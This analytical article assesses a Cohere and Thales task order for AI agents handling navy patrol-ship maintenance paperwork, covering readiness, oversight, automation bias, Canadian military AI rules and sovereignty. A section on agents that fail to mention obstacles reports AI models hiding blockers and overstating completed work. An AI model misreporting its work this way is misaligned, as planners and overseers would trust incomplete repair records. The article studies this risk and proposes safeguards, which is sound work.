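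The navy's 60% target allows for planned maintenance, and the department says it neither expects nor could manage to have every ship serviceable at once, so the target is more demanding than it looks. The navy nearly reached 60% in 2024–25 and exceeded it in the second half of that year. By then, the department had already moved the deadline from March 2025 to March 2032, according to The Hill Times' *New DND plan gives extra seven years*.

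Ship readiness fell by almost six points in 2025–26. The department says the government increased defence spending at an unprecedented scale that year and reached 2% of GDP, so more money evidently doesn't produce working ships within a year.

### Why ships are out of service

For the armed forces as a whole, the Department of National Defence's *Departmental Results Report 2024-25* (2025) lists shortages of trained people, limited industrial capacity, supply chain problems, lack of money, and ageing fleets and infrastructure. The navy missed its target that year because of a bad first half, which the department attributed to an extended work period for the Halifax-class frigates, crewing and materiel problems in the Kingston class, and mechanical trouble in the submarine HMCS *Windsor*.

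Thales supports only one of those three fleets, the Kingston class, and that work is under MWAV, while the AI task order is under AJISS. Even a very successful project would therefore not have addressed the causes the navy gave for its 2024–25 result.

Griffiths (2024), summarising the department's previous report for the *Naval Review* website, listed mechanical problems in the new Arctic and Offshore Patrol Ships alongside ageing frigates and submarines and a lack of personnel. Cohere's agents could probably help most with the patrol ships' mechanical problems, because when a new class of ship has recurring faults, an engineer benefits from quickly finding out how a sister ship's crew fixed the same one.

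Much of the other downtime is for heavy engineering work. Naval Today's *Irving Shipbuilding marks milestone in Canadian Navy's frigate refit* (2026) reported that HMCS *Halifax* came out of dock in October 2026 partway through a refit. The Pentagon says only one of Canada's four submarines is seaworthy at any given time. In November 2026, Shephard's *Canada’s submarine availability under pressure* reported that HMCS *Victoria* and *Windsor* were in deep maintenance with no confirmed return to operations, and that HMCS *Chicoutimi* was unlikely to go back to front-line duties. Trinh (2026), in *Canada extends maintenance contract for aging submarine fleet beyond delivery date*, reported that the government was extending Babcock Canada's contract to maintain the submarines by up to 18 years while it waits for German-built replacements. Better scheduling might shorten these jobs a little, but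 it can't increase the number of docks or welders.

Supply can also fail because the military has bought the wrong things. An October 2026 federal audit found that the military had used only about half of the ammunition it acquired for training and had gaps in its combat munitions, according to The Canadian Press' *Military overstocked on training ammo, left 'gaps' in combat munitions, audit says* (2026). If stocks of spare parts were similarly mismatched, an agent could request a pump seal within seconds of the defect report and still find none in stock.

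The department says shortages of qualified sailors also hurt readiness in 2024–25 and will continue to in the near term, despite better recruitment. The navy's new commander, Vice-Admiral Dan Charlebois, says it must grow by as much as 40% to crew the destroyers, submarines and support vessels it is acquiring (CBC, *New Royal Canadian Navy boss says service must grow*, 2026). Faster repairs will make more ships available, but the number of ready ships won't rise unless the navy finds those people.

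### From saved time to available ships

The companies' October release moves from less administrative work to faster maintenance and logistics, and from there to ships that are ready when the navy needs them. That argument has three premises:

1. Administrative work delays repairs.
2. Agents can do that work accurately enough.
3. The time they save becomes time in which a ship is usable.

#### Does administrative work delay repairs?

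Paperwork probably lowers ship readiness to some extent, but nobody has published how much. The department does not list it among the causes, though this is only weak evidence against it, since a heading like "supply chain issues" could include delayed parts requests. Hemmadi reported that the navy was looking for technology to help with scheduling and parts, which suggests that at least one of them was not running smoothly.

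To find out how much the project could raise readiness by speeding up paperwork, Thales and the navy could go through last year's repairs and count the days each ship was out of service only because a document or an approval was missing. The project could add at most that many usable days, which would be a small gain at five days per ship but could be a large one at 50.

#### Are agents accurate enough?

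AI agents have completed between 65% and about 83% of tasks in published tests on industrial equipment, but nobody has published a test on navy records. How accurate the agents need to be depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

In an example with invented numbers, each repair the agent handles correctly reaches the workshop one day sooner, but each error the human planner misses puts the wrong part on the dock and causes a 30-day delay. Over 100 repairs with three such errors, the agent saves 97 days and loses 90, for a net gain of seven. With four errors, it saves 96 days and loses 120. The break-even point is one undetected error in 31 repairs, or about 3%. In practice, an undetected error probably does lose much more time than a routine success saves, because a technician may discover the wrong part only when trying to fit it.

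This favours starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. If an agent finds the wrong page of a manual, the planner loses a few minutes. If an agent orders parts or moves a docking date, it must make far fewer errors, or a planner must check each action closely, which uses up some of the time saved.

#### Does saved time become ship time?

This is the weakest part of the argument, because several things can hold up a repair at once. Suppose the ship that is usable for 200 days a year spends 30 of its 165 days of downtime getting approval for one large repair, and agents halve this to 15 days. If nothing else was holding up the repair, the ship gains 15 usable days and its availability rises from 55% to 59% (215/365).

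Now suppose that the repair also needs a dock. Work can start only when both the approval and the dock are there, so the longer wait decides:

| Days until a dock is free | Start of repair before agents | Start of repair with agents | Usable days gained | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day 30 | Day 15 | 15 | 59% |
| 20 | Day 30 | Day 20 | 10 | 58% |
| 40 | Day 40 | Day 40 | 0 | 55% |

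In the last case the agents have done exactly what Thales paid for, and the ship is no better off.

Waiting for a part that is already on order works just like waiting for a dock, but if nobody can order the part until the paperwork is finished, the delays add up. A repair with 30 days of paperwork followed by 60 days of delivery starts on day 90. Halving the paperwork saves the full 15 days, even though most of the wait is for delivery. Agents would therefore help most early in a repair, with diagnosis and parts requests, and very little with reports that people write while the ship is waiting anyway.

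A gain of 15 days per ship would be well worth having. Across six patrol ships, it would add 90 ship-days a year, nearly half of what one more ship like the one in the example would provide. But the estimate assumes that every ship loses 30 days a year to purely administrative delay and that agents can halve that loss, and both assumptions look generous. A gain of one or two percentage points in availability seems more likely, and it is quite possible that there would be no measurable gain.

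Preventing breakdowns could raise availability more. If the crew used a good forecast to replace a bearing during a planned stop and avoided a 40-day breakdown, availability in the example would rise to 66%. But that would be predictive maintenance, which is not part of the announced work.

The companies also expect automation to "expand the capacity of the AJISS program", and the contract's two support ships have yet to enter service. If agents let the same planners look after eight ships instead of six without longer delays, the navy would benefit, but this would not show up in availability figures because no ship would spend an extra day at sea. The release also refers to having the best vessel available "at the time it is needed", and ten extra days just before an Arctic deployment are worth more than ten in a quiet month.

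### Evidence from other military programmes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the share of F-35 fighters able to perform all their missions fell to 25% in fiscal year 2025, continuing a decline (Scanlon, 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*). The GAO has no product to sell, but it measured the readiness of a fleet and did not test AI, so the figure doesn't show whether software would help.

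The Canadian project can borrow the stricter measure, which counts only ships able to perform all their tasks. A patrol ship that can sail but can't launch its helicopter is still useful for some purposes, but a single availability figure doesn't distinguish it from a fully working ship. If the navy also reported how many ships could perform at least some of their tasks, it would be harder to improve the numbers by sending half-repaired ships back to sea.

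GAO has also examined the US Navy's surface ships and found that maintenance delays, casualty reports and cannibalisation of parts had increased while days under way had decreased, according to the Associated Press' *Navy ships face growing maintenance delays, costs, watchdog reports* (2023). In US Navy usage, a casualty report is a notice of an equipment failure that affects a ship's ability to do its job. Cannibalisation means taking a working part from one ship to repair another, usually because the store has no spare. Faster paperwork helps least in that situation, unless slow paperwork is the reason nobody ordered a spare in time.

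#### Contextere and the Hercules aircraft

The closest Canadian parallel is in the air force. On 27 October 2026, three weeks after the navy task order, Lockheed Martin's Canadian subsidiary and the Ottawa company Contextere announced a $10-million contract for AI to support the CC-130J Hercules transport fleet. *Lockheed Martin taps Contextere to integrate AI platform into RCAF fleet* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the two companies and the air force will build a platform called iMAPLE (Intelligent Maintenance, Asset, Personnel and Learning Environment). They will base it on Madison, an existing product that Contextere describes as "Siri for the industrial worker".

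Like Thales, Lockheed Martin is a foreign-owned contractor that supports a Canadian fleet, has hired a Canadian AI company and will count the work towards its industrial obligations. The two projects differ mainly in where they would save time. Contextere's product began as an assistant for the technician doing the repair, and iMAPLE also covers training and workforce readiness, while the announced navy work is mostly administrative. If the bottleneck is a shortage of experienced technicians, which is among the problems the department reports, Contextere's approach addresses it more directly because it could help junior technicians finish repairs faster.

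The evidence is no better than for the navy project, however. Contextere said that decisions made with iMAPLE's support "could" improve aircraft availability, maintenance efficiency and fleet readiness, and Riehl reported no figures for any of them. Lockheed Martin had put just under $1.4 million into Contextere in 2017 to develop a maintenance assistant. It returned nine years later with a larger contract, which suggests it saw something useful in the product. But it needed Canadian projects anyway to meet its obligations, so the new contract is weak evidence that the assistant makes more aircraft available.

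| Programme | What is public | Measured effect of AI on availability |
|---|---|---|
| US F-35 fleet | GAO's readiness figures | Not a test of AI |
| US Navy surface ships | GAO's findings on delays, failures, cannibalisation and days under way | Not a test of AI |
| Contextere and Lockheed Martin, Hercules | Contract value and intended gains | None reported |
| Cohere and Thales, patrol ships | Task order and intended gains | None reported |

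### Figures that would show whether the project works

The national serviceability figure is a poor measure of the agents' effect. Before any agents were involved, it rose by 14 points in one year and fell by almost six in the next. If the patrol ships made up a fifth of the ships it covers, a four-point gain for each would raise the national figure by only 0.8 points.

Availability of the patrol ships alone would be a better measure, but there are only six of them. A single ship in dock for six months can lower the average for all six by up to eight points, twice the gain in the example above. HMCS *Harry DeWolf* had its first major docking in 2025, so if the navy compared 2025 with a later year that had no such docking, the agents would get credit for an improvement caused by the docking schedule. Investing in ships can also make a navy look worse for years. The Department of National Defence's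 *Evaluation of Naval Forces*, which covers work done in 2012 and 2013, found that the navy had trouble meeting some readiness requirements because modernisation had taken frigates out of use and money was short, although it still carried out the operations the government asked of it.

Individual repairs are much more numerous than ships. For each one, Thales could publish the averages before and after agents arrive of:

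- the days from the defect report to a complete parts request, and from the report to the ship's return to service
- the days of downtime due to approvals, parts, docks, technicians and crew, counted separately
- the planners' hours, including time spent checking and correcting the agent's drafts
- the share of repairs with a wrong part, a repeated job or a missed fault

The most important measure is how soon ships return to service. If parts requests take three days instead of ten but ships return no sooner, something other than paperwork was keeping them in port. The planners' hours would then show whether the project had at least saved labour.

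Thales and the navy should also agree on how to define readiness before they start. The department's figure for planned readiness achieved for its core missions in 2022–23 was 41% in one document and 27% in a later one, perhaps because the department changed how it counted. A revision that large would obscure any effect the agents could plausibly have.

A randomised trial would be the most convincing design. For six months, Thales could randomly assign half of the incoming defect reports to planners who use the agents and the other half to planners who don't. Urgent safety defects could stay outside the trial. Repairs planned with the agents might finish sooner only because they get scarce parts and docks first, which delays the other repairs. The navy would therefore also need to check that total downtime fell, which it could do by introducing the agents on three patrol ships first and on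 the other three later.

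## Human oversight and the limits of military use

The companies described their work very differently in their two announcements. In December 2025, Thales wrote of tools to "enhance intelligence and operational decision-making", and Ivan Zhang of Cohere promised "actionable intelligence at operational speed". Their October 2026 release on WebWire was mostly about paperwork.

| | December 2025 | October 2026 |
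|---|---|---|
| What they announced | A partnership agreement | A task order under AJISS |
| Stated uses | Intelligence, operational decision-making, real-time analysis of naval environments | Administrative work, maintenance and logistics |
| Role of people | A general line about Thales products "keeping humans in control" | Human oversight, with navy personnel "firmly in control" |
| Possible later uses | Joint research on agentic AI in defence | Predictive maintenance, knowledge management, operational planning |

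The narrower October text doesn't show that the companies have dropped their earlier plans. It describes a single order from the navy, so it would be narrower even if those plans hadn't changed. The December agreement still provides for joint research on other defence uses, and the October text lists operational planning among the things agents might do later.

The December wording does not prove that the companies were planning anything close to combat, either. "Intelligence" can mean reports on an enemy or just useful information, and neither release mentions weapons or targets. The defence trade magazine Vanguard took the broader reading. Its article included threat signals among the data that agents could interpret, and listed maintenance, logistics, situational awareness and operational decision support together as uses.

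The October release is a better guide to what the navy has ordered than the December release, which better reflects what the companies would like to sell. The navy probably started with paperwork because mistakes there do little harm, though this is a guess.

### Three kinds of oversight

Human oversight means arrangements by which a person can check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds:

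- Approval before each action, or a human "in the loop". The agent can't proceed until a person agrees.
- Supervision with power to intervene, or "on the loop". The agent acts by itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong.
- Review afterwards, or "over the loop". A person sets the objectives and later examines the overall results.

How well each one works depends on the task:

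| | Approval before each action | Supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a parts order | Works well, but uses planners' time | Works if planners have a few hours to cancel an order | Enough for cheap, common parts |
| Postponing a safety inspection | Necessary | Weak, because a missing inspection sets off no alarm | Too late once the ship has sailed |
| Ranking ships for deployment | Easy on paper, hard to do well | Little to interrupt | Slow, with few cases to learn from |

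A planner who approves an order for a pump seal can compare the part number with the ship's equipment register. For boxes of filters, checking a sample of orders each month would be enough. This might also reveal a pattern that is hard to see one order at a time, such as the agent always choosing the wrong filter for one ship.

If an agent postpones a safety inspection, harm can occur before anyone reviews the decision. Suppose an inspection of the fire-suppression system is due on Friday and the navy decides to sail the ship on Thursday. An agent trying to resolve the clash might move the inspection to the week after the voyage. A supervisor would see a changed calendar entry, but everything aboard would look the same. The ship should not sail until an engineer responsible for safety has approved the delay or carried out the inspection. Approval from a scheduler who mainly wants the ship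 to leave on time would be a weak safeguard.

A commander may miss an agent's mistakes even when it ranks ships, which can look like the safest of these tasks because the agent only produces a list and the commander chooses from it. With an hour to decide, the commander may look closely at the top two ships and never learn that the agent put another one last because of a fault that technicians repaired yesterday. To check the ranking properly, the commander's staff would have to check every ship's repairs, crew and stores, and how much weight the agent gave to each, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Later review wouldn't help much either, since there are only six patrol ships and the navy never finds out how the ones it left in port would have performed.

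The announced work is closest to the parts order. But "human oversight" would accurately describe every arrangement in the table, including the weak ones, so the navy's sailors can learn very little from the phrase about how safe the system is.

### Automation bias

Approval is useful only if the person approving would notice a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong.

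*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
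|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Whether the navy's agents save any time could depend on rates like these. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each correct repair reached the workshop a day sooner and each undetected error lost 30 days. Suppose that 5 of every 100 drafts contain an error. If planners catch errors as rarely as the inexperienced radiologists did, about four get through and the navy loses 24 days. If planners do as well as the very experienced radiologists, fewer than three get through and the navy gains about 16 days.

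Planners would probably do better than that, because rating a mammogram takes judgement, while a planner can look up a part number. But 30% of the experiment's suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and an agent that is right 95% of the time gives people less reason to stay alert.

Human oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when fixing them took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a planner can approve a draft with one click but has to reopen six records to correct it, the planner will approve some bad drafts at the end of a long shift.

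People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 9% or lower in both groups, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A planner who rejects correct advice will redo good drafts from scratch, which is safe but means the navy is paying for software that saves no time.

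One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found that this helped. A planner could note the likely fault before opening the agent's draft, at least for expensive repairs. Thales could also put known mistakes into practice drafts and count how many the planners catch, which would be far more informative than another promise of oversight.

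### Obstacles that an agent fails to mention

A planner can check what is in a draft much more easily than what the agent left out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November 2026 launch announcement for the two models, reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

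In a repair record, such an omission could do lasting damage. Suppose the agent in the leaking pump example can't open the repair history. If it says so, the planner looks up the history by hand and finds that someone replaced the same seal five months ago. If it doesn't, the planner sees a tidy draft that orders another seal, and the worn shaft stays in the pump. Later engineers and agents may read the record and conclude that somebody checked for earlier failures and found none.

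OpenAI was testing its own models, which nobody has said the navy will use, so the results aren't evidence about Cohere's models. But other agents in Patel and colleagues' maintenance tests also overstated what they had completed, which suggests that the risk isn't confined to one company. The navy can rely less on models to report their own failures by having the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools, automatically write every failed lookup into the draft.

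### Canadian rules on military AI

The Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces (DND/CAF) released an AI strategy in 2024. DND/CAF's *Guiding Principles* require human involvement to match a system's risk and impact. It may be minimal for low-risk uses, but a human must always remain in the loop for lethal force. The principles therefore allow light oversight of parts orders but set no specific requirement for uses in between, such as moving inspections or ranking ships.

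Canada's allies have a similar gap. *Charting the way forward*, by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes growing acceptance that military AI needs an appropriate role for human judgement, but also the lack of a specific blueprint for responsible use.

The strategy has stricter documentation requirements. DND/CAF's *Line of Effort 3*, the strategy's chapter on ethics, safety and trust, requires the military to justify and document decisions to augment human judgement with AI, and to make the resulting decisions traceable. Everyone who develops, buys or uses the system must understand their own responsibility and authority. DND/CAF also promises a set of ethics principles and a risk framework, and says it will encourage suppliers to put AI principles into practice. If the navy has followed these requirements for the AJISS task, there is already a written record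 of why it needs the agents and who is responsible for them, but the navy has not published one.

The military has since set up an AI Centre to carry out the strategy. According to DND/CAF's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026), the Centre was established in the summer of 2024, provides responsible AI frameworks and keeps an inventory of AI projects. Its guidance is on an internal site, so outsiders can't tell what it would require of this project.

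*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. If the Canadian navy did the same with repair records and kept no central record of AI use, nobody could later identify the work orders that agents had drafted and check whether they contained more errors. Each work order would need a mark showing what the agent wrote and who approved it, because a list of projects would not provide that detail.

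#### The federal directive on automated decisions

The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into use. It also requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary software, and a human to make the final choice when a decision has a high impact.

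The directive almost certainly doesn't apply to the work announced in October. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, sets out five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

| Condition | The navy project |
|---|---|
| A federal department uses the system | Unclear. The directive covers National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which include the navy |
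| It dates from after 1 April 2020 | Yes |
| It makes or supports an administrative decision, one that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests | Almost certainly not |
| It replaces or assists human judgement | Probably, for some tasks |
| It is in use on real cases, even as a pilot | Nobody has announced this yet |

Ordering a pump seal does not change anyone's legal rights. The guide also lists repetitive clerical tasks and drafting documents as examples of work outside the directive. National security systems are exempt too, but the government wants departments that use them for administrative decisions to comply as far as security allows.

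The answer could change if the agents' work fed into decisions about people or businesses. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision. If National Defence used an agent's summary of a botched repair to decide whether to investigate a civilian technician, the department would probably have to comply, unless the security exemption applied. Choosing between suppliers might also count, but under AJISS, Thales, which is not a department, holds the competitions among subcontractors.

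The directive's scope depends on legal effects, not physical danger. It covers an agent that helps an official assess a benefits claim, but probably not one that helps postpone a fire-system inspection. The navy's ordinary engineering and safety rules presumably cover the inspection, and they matter more here than any AI policy. The navy could follow the directive voluntarily, as the government suggests for systems the directive doesn't cover, and publishing an impact assessment would resolve many of the open questions about this project.

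### Cohere's policy on military use

Cohere's usage policy, last updated in November 2024, doesn't ban military customers. Two of its prohibitions matter most for defence work. One covers activities related to the production, sale, trafficking or marketing of weapons. The other covers "high risk activities", including any in which the use or failure of the software could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or severe damage to property. Back-office uses, such as document summarisation and internal knowledge agents, don't count as high risk.

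Ordering parts clearly falls under the back-office exemption. Postponing a safety inspection does not, at least on a plain reading, because a bad decision could kill someone. Ranking ships for a supply run would probably be acceptable, but choosing targets would not. The weapons clause doesn't mention repairing or using weapons, so an agent could probably order a spare part for a patrol ship's gun without violating the clause.

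The policy is a weak safeguard on its own. Cohere can change it by posting a new version, and its contract with Thales may contain different terms. Cohere also can't watch what a customer does on an air-gapped machine, so it would usually have to rely on reports of violations.

Cohere has said little about which defence customers it would turn down. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Cohere says it is not working with Palantir* that Cohere denied any partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company that supplies the US military. Cohere said the two companies had taken part in a short pilot, which ended in 2024 without revenue. McLauchlan asked for more clarity on how Cohere chooses the companies it works with, but the article contains no answer.

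### Arguments for and against commercial models in defence support

The best argument in favour starts with the navy's shortage of sailors and experienced technicians, who have less time for other work when they have to fill out forms. Commercial models already exist, so the navy can try one without paying to train its own. In most support work, a person can check the output against a record and undo a mistake before it does much harm.

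Canadian officials have made parts of this case. Bill Blair, then defence minister, told a summit in Seoul in 2024 that AI should "improve the work of our military personnel but not to replace it", according to the Saskatoon radio station CKOM. In DND/CAF's *Foreword from the Deputy Minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff*, the heads of the department and the armed forces argued that AI could make them better stewards of public resources. The AI strategy included ship maintenance from the start, and in March 2024 Griffiths pointed to its section on using machine learning to predict failures on navy ships.

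Some scholars who want tighter rules accept that refusing AI has drawbacks. Branka Marijan, who writes for Project Ploughshares and follows disarmament talks at the United Nations, argues in *Trust by Design?* that governance has to balance the harms of using AI too much against the benefits armed forces lose by using it too little. Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, goes further and says that armed forces will integrate AI and the only question left is how deeply. That forecast may well be right, but it isn't a reason to approve any particular use.

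The strongest objection is about accountability, and it applies to support work as much as to weapons. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, Ontario, asks whether a technology makes people in a military more or less accountable for the resulting harm, across every process in which it plays a role. Suppose a sailor is burned because an AI agent postponed an inspection. An engineer approved a draft that looked fine, Thales installed the system, Cohere trained the model and the navy set the sailing date. The Thales joint venture is liable to the navy under its contract, but that doesn't settle which person should have stopped the ship from sailing.

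Project Ploughshares' *Responsible AI for defence applications* adds a concern about using "black box" models, whose workings even their designers don't understand, in safety-critical and military decisions. This matters a great deal when a model ranks ships, because there is no catalogue in which a planner can look up the right ranking. It matters less for a parts order, where a planner can see that a part number is wrong without knowing how the model arrived at it.

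The case for using the agents seems convincing for parts orders and similar drafts, as long as a planner approves them and has time to check them properly. For inspections and deployment rankings, the critics' case is stronger until someone publishes evidence that people catch the agents' mistakes.

### Whether support work leads to combat use

Some of the unease about the partnership concerns what might come after maintenance. Policy Options (2025), a Canadian public affairs magazine, linked Cohere's memorandum with the federal government, which is about improving public services, to a wider use of AI that "will inevitably shape choices in national defence". For ship support, the worry can be put as an argument with four premises:

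1. Maintaining warships already contributes to combat.
2. The same software could do combat work.
3. Once the navy has installed it, expanding its use becomes easier.
4. No existing rule would stop the expansion.

The first premise is true but doesn't prove much. A broken warship can't fight until it is repaired, but a navy also depends on welders, cooks and fuel suppliers, and hardly anyone would say that they help to choose targets. People who object to any work for the armed forces can consistently object to this project too. For everyone else, it matters how closely the software is involved in decisions about using force, and ordering parts is far removed from those decisions.

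An agent that searches repair histories and ranks jobs by urgency could also search intelligence reports and rank threats if it were given different documents and tools. Thales's December definition of agentic AI fits both uses. But performance transfers much less easily than software. Maintenance agents already do far worse on some sets of records than on others, and intelligence work adds the difficulty that an enemy tries to deceive the people who collect the information. A company could probably build a demonstration quickly, but it would not show whether the agent was fit for use in war.

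The third premise is more persuasive. After the navy has approved the servers, connected its records and trained its staff, each further use costs less. The joint research gives the companies a reason to look for such uses, and Cohere also has agreements concerning submarines and surveillance aircraft. One reply is that AJISS is a contract for in-service support, so the navy would presumably need a different contract to buy targeting software. Another is that the military can buy combat software without a maintenance project, and cancelling Cohere's would not stop it from buying elsewhere. McLauchlan noted that National Defence had paid Palantir $46.8 million for its software by 2026, and that a Palantir AI system had reportedly played a part in US strikes on Iran.

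These replies work better for targeting than for planning. Bode points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that armed forces use AI in many areas besides weapons. An agent that tracks which ships are fit to sail could easily start suggesting which one to send, and the navy might see this as a small addition to a maintenance tool.

The fourth premise is partly right. The AI strategy requires a human in the loop for lethal force, and Cohere's policy rules out uses that could be expected to cause death, but the military and the company could each change its own rule without a vote in Parliament. International law may not provide a firmer rule soon. In a *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Craig Martin describes Canada's stance on lethal autonomous weapons as ambiguous and urges it to support negotiations on the current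 draft text. Even a firm rule that humans must decide would do little about software that only recommends, because a commander who accepts the top-ranked option without checking it, much as the radiologists accepted wrong ratings, would still comply with the rule.

The agents' work therefore seems unlikely to expand from ordering parts to operating autonomous weapons, but it seems quite likely to expand from planning repairs to planning deployments if the repair planning goes well. The navy probably wouldn't have to announce that change. To prevent an unnoticed expansion, the navy could list the permitted uses in the task order and require a new, public approval before the agents take on anything beyond maintenance.

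## Sovereign AI and who controls the system

Thales and Cohere both call the navy's system sovereign. In Thales's December 2025 announcement, Ian Krepps of Thales Canada promised "sovereign AI-powered capabilities" and Ivan Zhang of Cohere promised "sovereign AI solutions". The first line of their October 2026 WebWire release includes the phrase "sovereign AI technologies". The companies did not define the word "sovereign" in either text.

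Sovereign AI is, roughly, AI that a country can use and control and that no other state or foreign company can cut off or access. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, Nolan (2026) found that some people use the term to mean control of the data, some the ability to train a leading model from scratch, and some only keeping sensitive information inside a country's borders. A government or company can therefore claim progress on sovereign AI without attempting the harder versions of it.

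Canada has avoided a single formal definition of sovereign AI, according to BetaKit's opinion piece *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty*. The closest thing to one comes from Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, who said in 2025 that the most important point was that "sensitive data is subject to Canadian law" (BetaKit, *Canada hopes to build a sovereign cloud to counter US dominance*). His remark covers who can read the data but doesn't address who can turn off the AI.

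### What the word can mean

| Meaning | What is public about the navy project | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data stays in Canada | Zhang says the agents can work in "disconnected environments" | Where the records and the software will be |
| The supplier is Canadian | Cohere is from Toronto, but Thales Canada has a French parent | Who will own what they develop together |
| Canadians operate the computers | Cohere lets customers run its software themselves | Whether the navy, Thales or a cloud company will run it |
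| Only Canadian law can compel access | The navy and Thales Canada are both in Canada | Whether a foreign company will hold any copies |
| Canada can change the model, and nobody else can switch it off | Cohere says it can't revoke service on customers' disconnected systems | The model, its licence and who decides on updates |
| The chips are Canadian | Cohere's hardware requirements list chips from Nvidia, an American company | Which computers the project will use |

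A system can be sovereign in some ways and not in others. If a Toronto company rents American-run servers in Ontario, the supplier is Canadian and the data is in Canada, but a US court may still be able to obtain the records. If the navy runs an American model on its own isolated computers, the supplier is foreign, but nobody in the United States can read the records or stop the model.

For the work announced in October, a leak would be worse than a shutdown. Repair records show which of the fleet's six patrol ships can't sail and why, which would be useful to a hostile navy. If the agents stopped working for a few weeks, planners could go back to drafting parts requests by hand, unless the navy or Thales had cut planners' jobs because of the agents. A shutdown would also matter much more if the navy had started using the agents to plan deployments.

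### Gomez's three tests

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has proposed a stricter standard than Solomon's. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, complained that people often treat sovereignty as "branding and marketing" and offered three tests:

1. **Control of the model.** The customer can adapt the model to its own needs and decides how and when to update it.
2. **Control of data.** The computers are in the country, only authorised people can use or update them, and no company has remote access.
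3. **The ability to keep running without the provider.** The customer can move the same system to another cloud or to its own premises, and it keeps working if outside services shut down.

Gomez sells software that customers can install on their own computers, so the tests unsurprisingly favour this arrangement. They are still good tests, and harder to pass than a rule about where a data centre is located. But none of them concerns the supplier's nationality, its shareholders or the origin of its chips. The navy could pass all three by installing an openly available American model on its own machines.

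#### Control of the model

Command A+, the most likely Cohere model, would do well on these three tests because its licence is open and nobody can remotely update an isolated machine. But the companies haven't named the model, and Cohere's North platform can also use other companies' models. If the navy's version sent its requests to a model on an American company's servers, it would fail all three tests.

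It is also unclear whether Thales or the navy counts as the customer. Thales presumably buys the software from Cohere, so Thales may have the right to decide on updates unless the navy has reserved it. The right to refuse an update is less useful than it seems, because a navy that refuses one keeps the old version's faults.

#### Control of data

Thales probably has most of the relevant records already, because AJISS requires it to exchange maintenance data with the government. The new exposure is any data that reaches Cohere or a company that hosts the software.

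Troubleshooting is a likely way for records to leave the system. When an agent mishandles a request, Cohere's engineers may want to see what went wrong, and the request may contain part of a ship's repair history. They could examine it on site instead of having the file sent to them. Cohere seems to be preparing for such on-site work. Hemmadi reported that technical staff on its public-sector team must be Canadian citizens and ideally have top-secret clearance.

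#### Running without the provider

The navy should apply this test to both of its providers, Cohere and Thales. Cohere supplies the AI, but Thales will probably build the connections to the parts catalogue, the work orders and the ships' schedules. If only Thales staff can repair those connections, Thales controls the system in practice, even if the server is in a locked room at a naval base.

A two-week drill would show how well the navy could run the system on its own. Navy personnel would process real defect reports with outside connections switched off and no help from either company. They would also have to restore the system from a backup on different hardware, since Gomez's test includes being able to move it. Nobody has announced such a drill or said whether navy personnel will be trained to run the system.

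### Thales's promise of Canadian ownership

Jennifer Tumminio of Thales told Hemmadi that the deal would ensure that advanced AI for defence "is developed in Canada, by Canadians, and remains Canadian-owned". This is an odd promise from the Canadian subsidiary of a French company, since anything Thales Canada owns belongs indirectly to its parent in Paris.

The promise makes most sense if it refers only to Cohere's models, because the rest of the system is harder to classify. For example, if a Canadian engineer at Thales in Montreal writes the software that lets the agent reserve a pump seal, that software would still be French-owned unless the contract assigns it to Cohere or the government. The December agreement also covers joint research, and the companies haven't said who will own the results.

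The claim "by Canadians" has some support. The Montreal office of Thales's AI unit is assisting with the task order, and Cohere has a citizenship rule for its public-sector team. But Cohere, which makes the language model, also has offices in San Francisco, New York, London, Paris and Seoul, according to the October release on WebWire, so it would be surprising if only Canadians had worked on the model.

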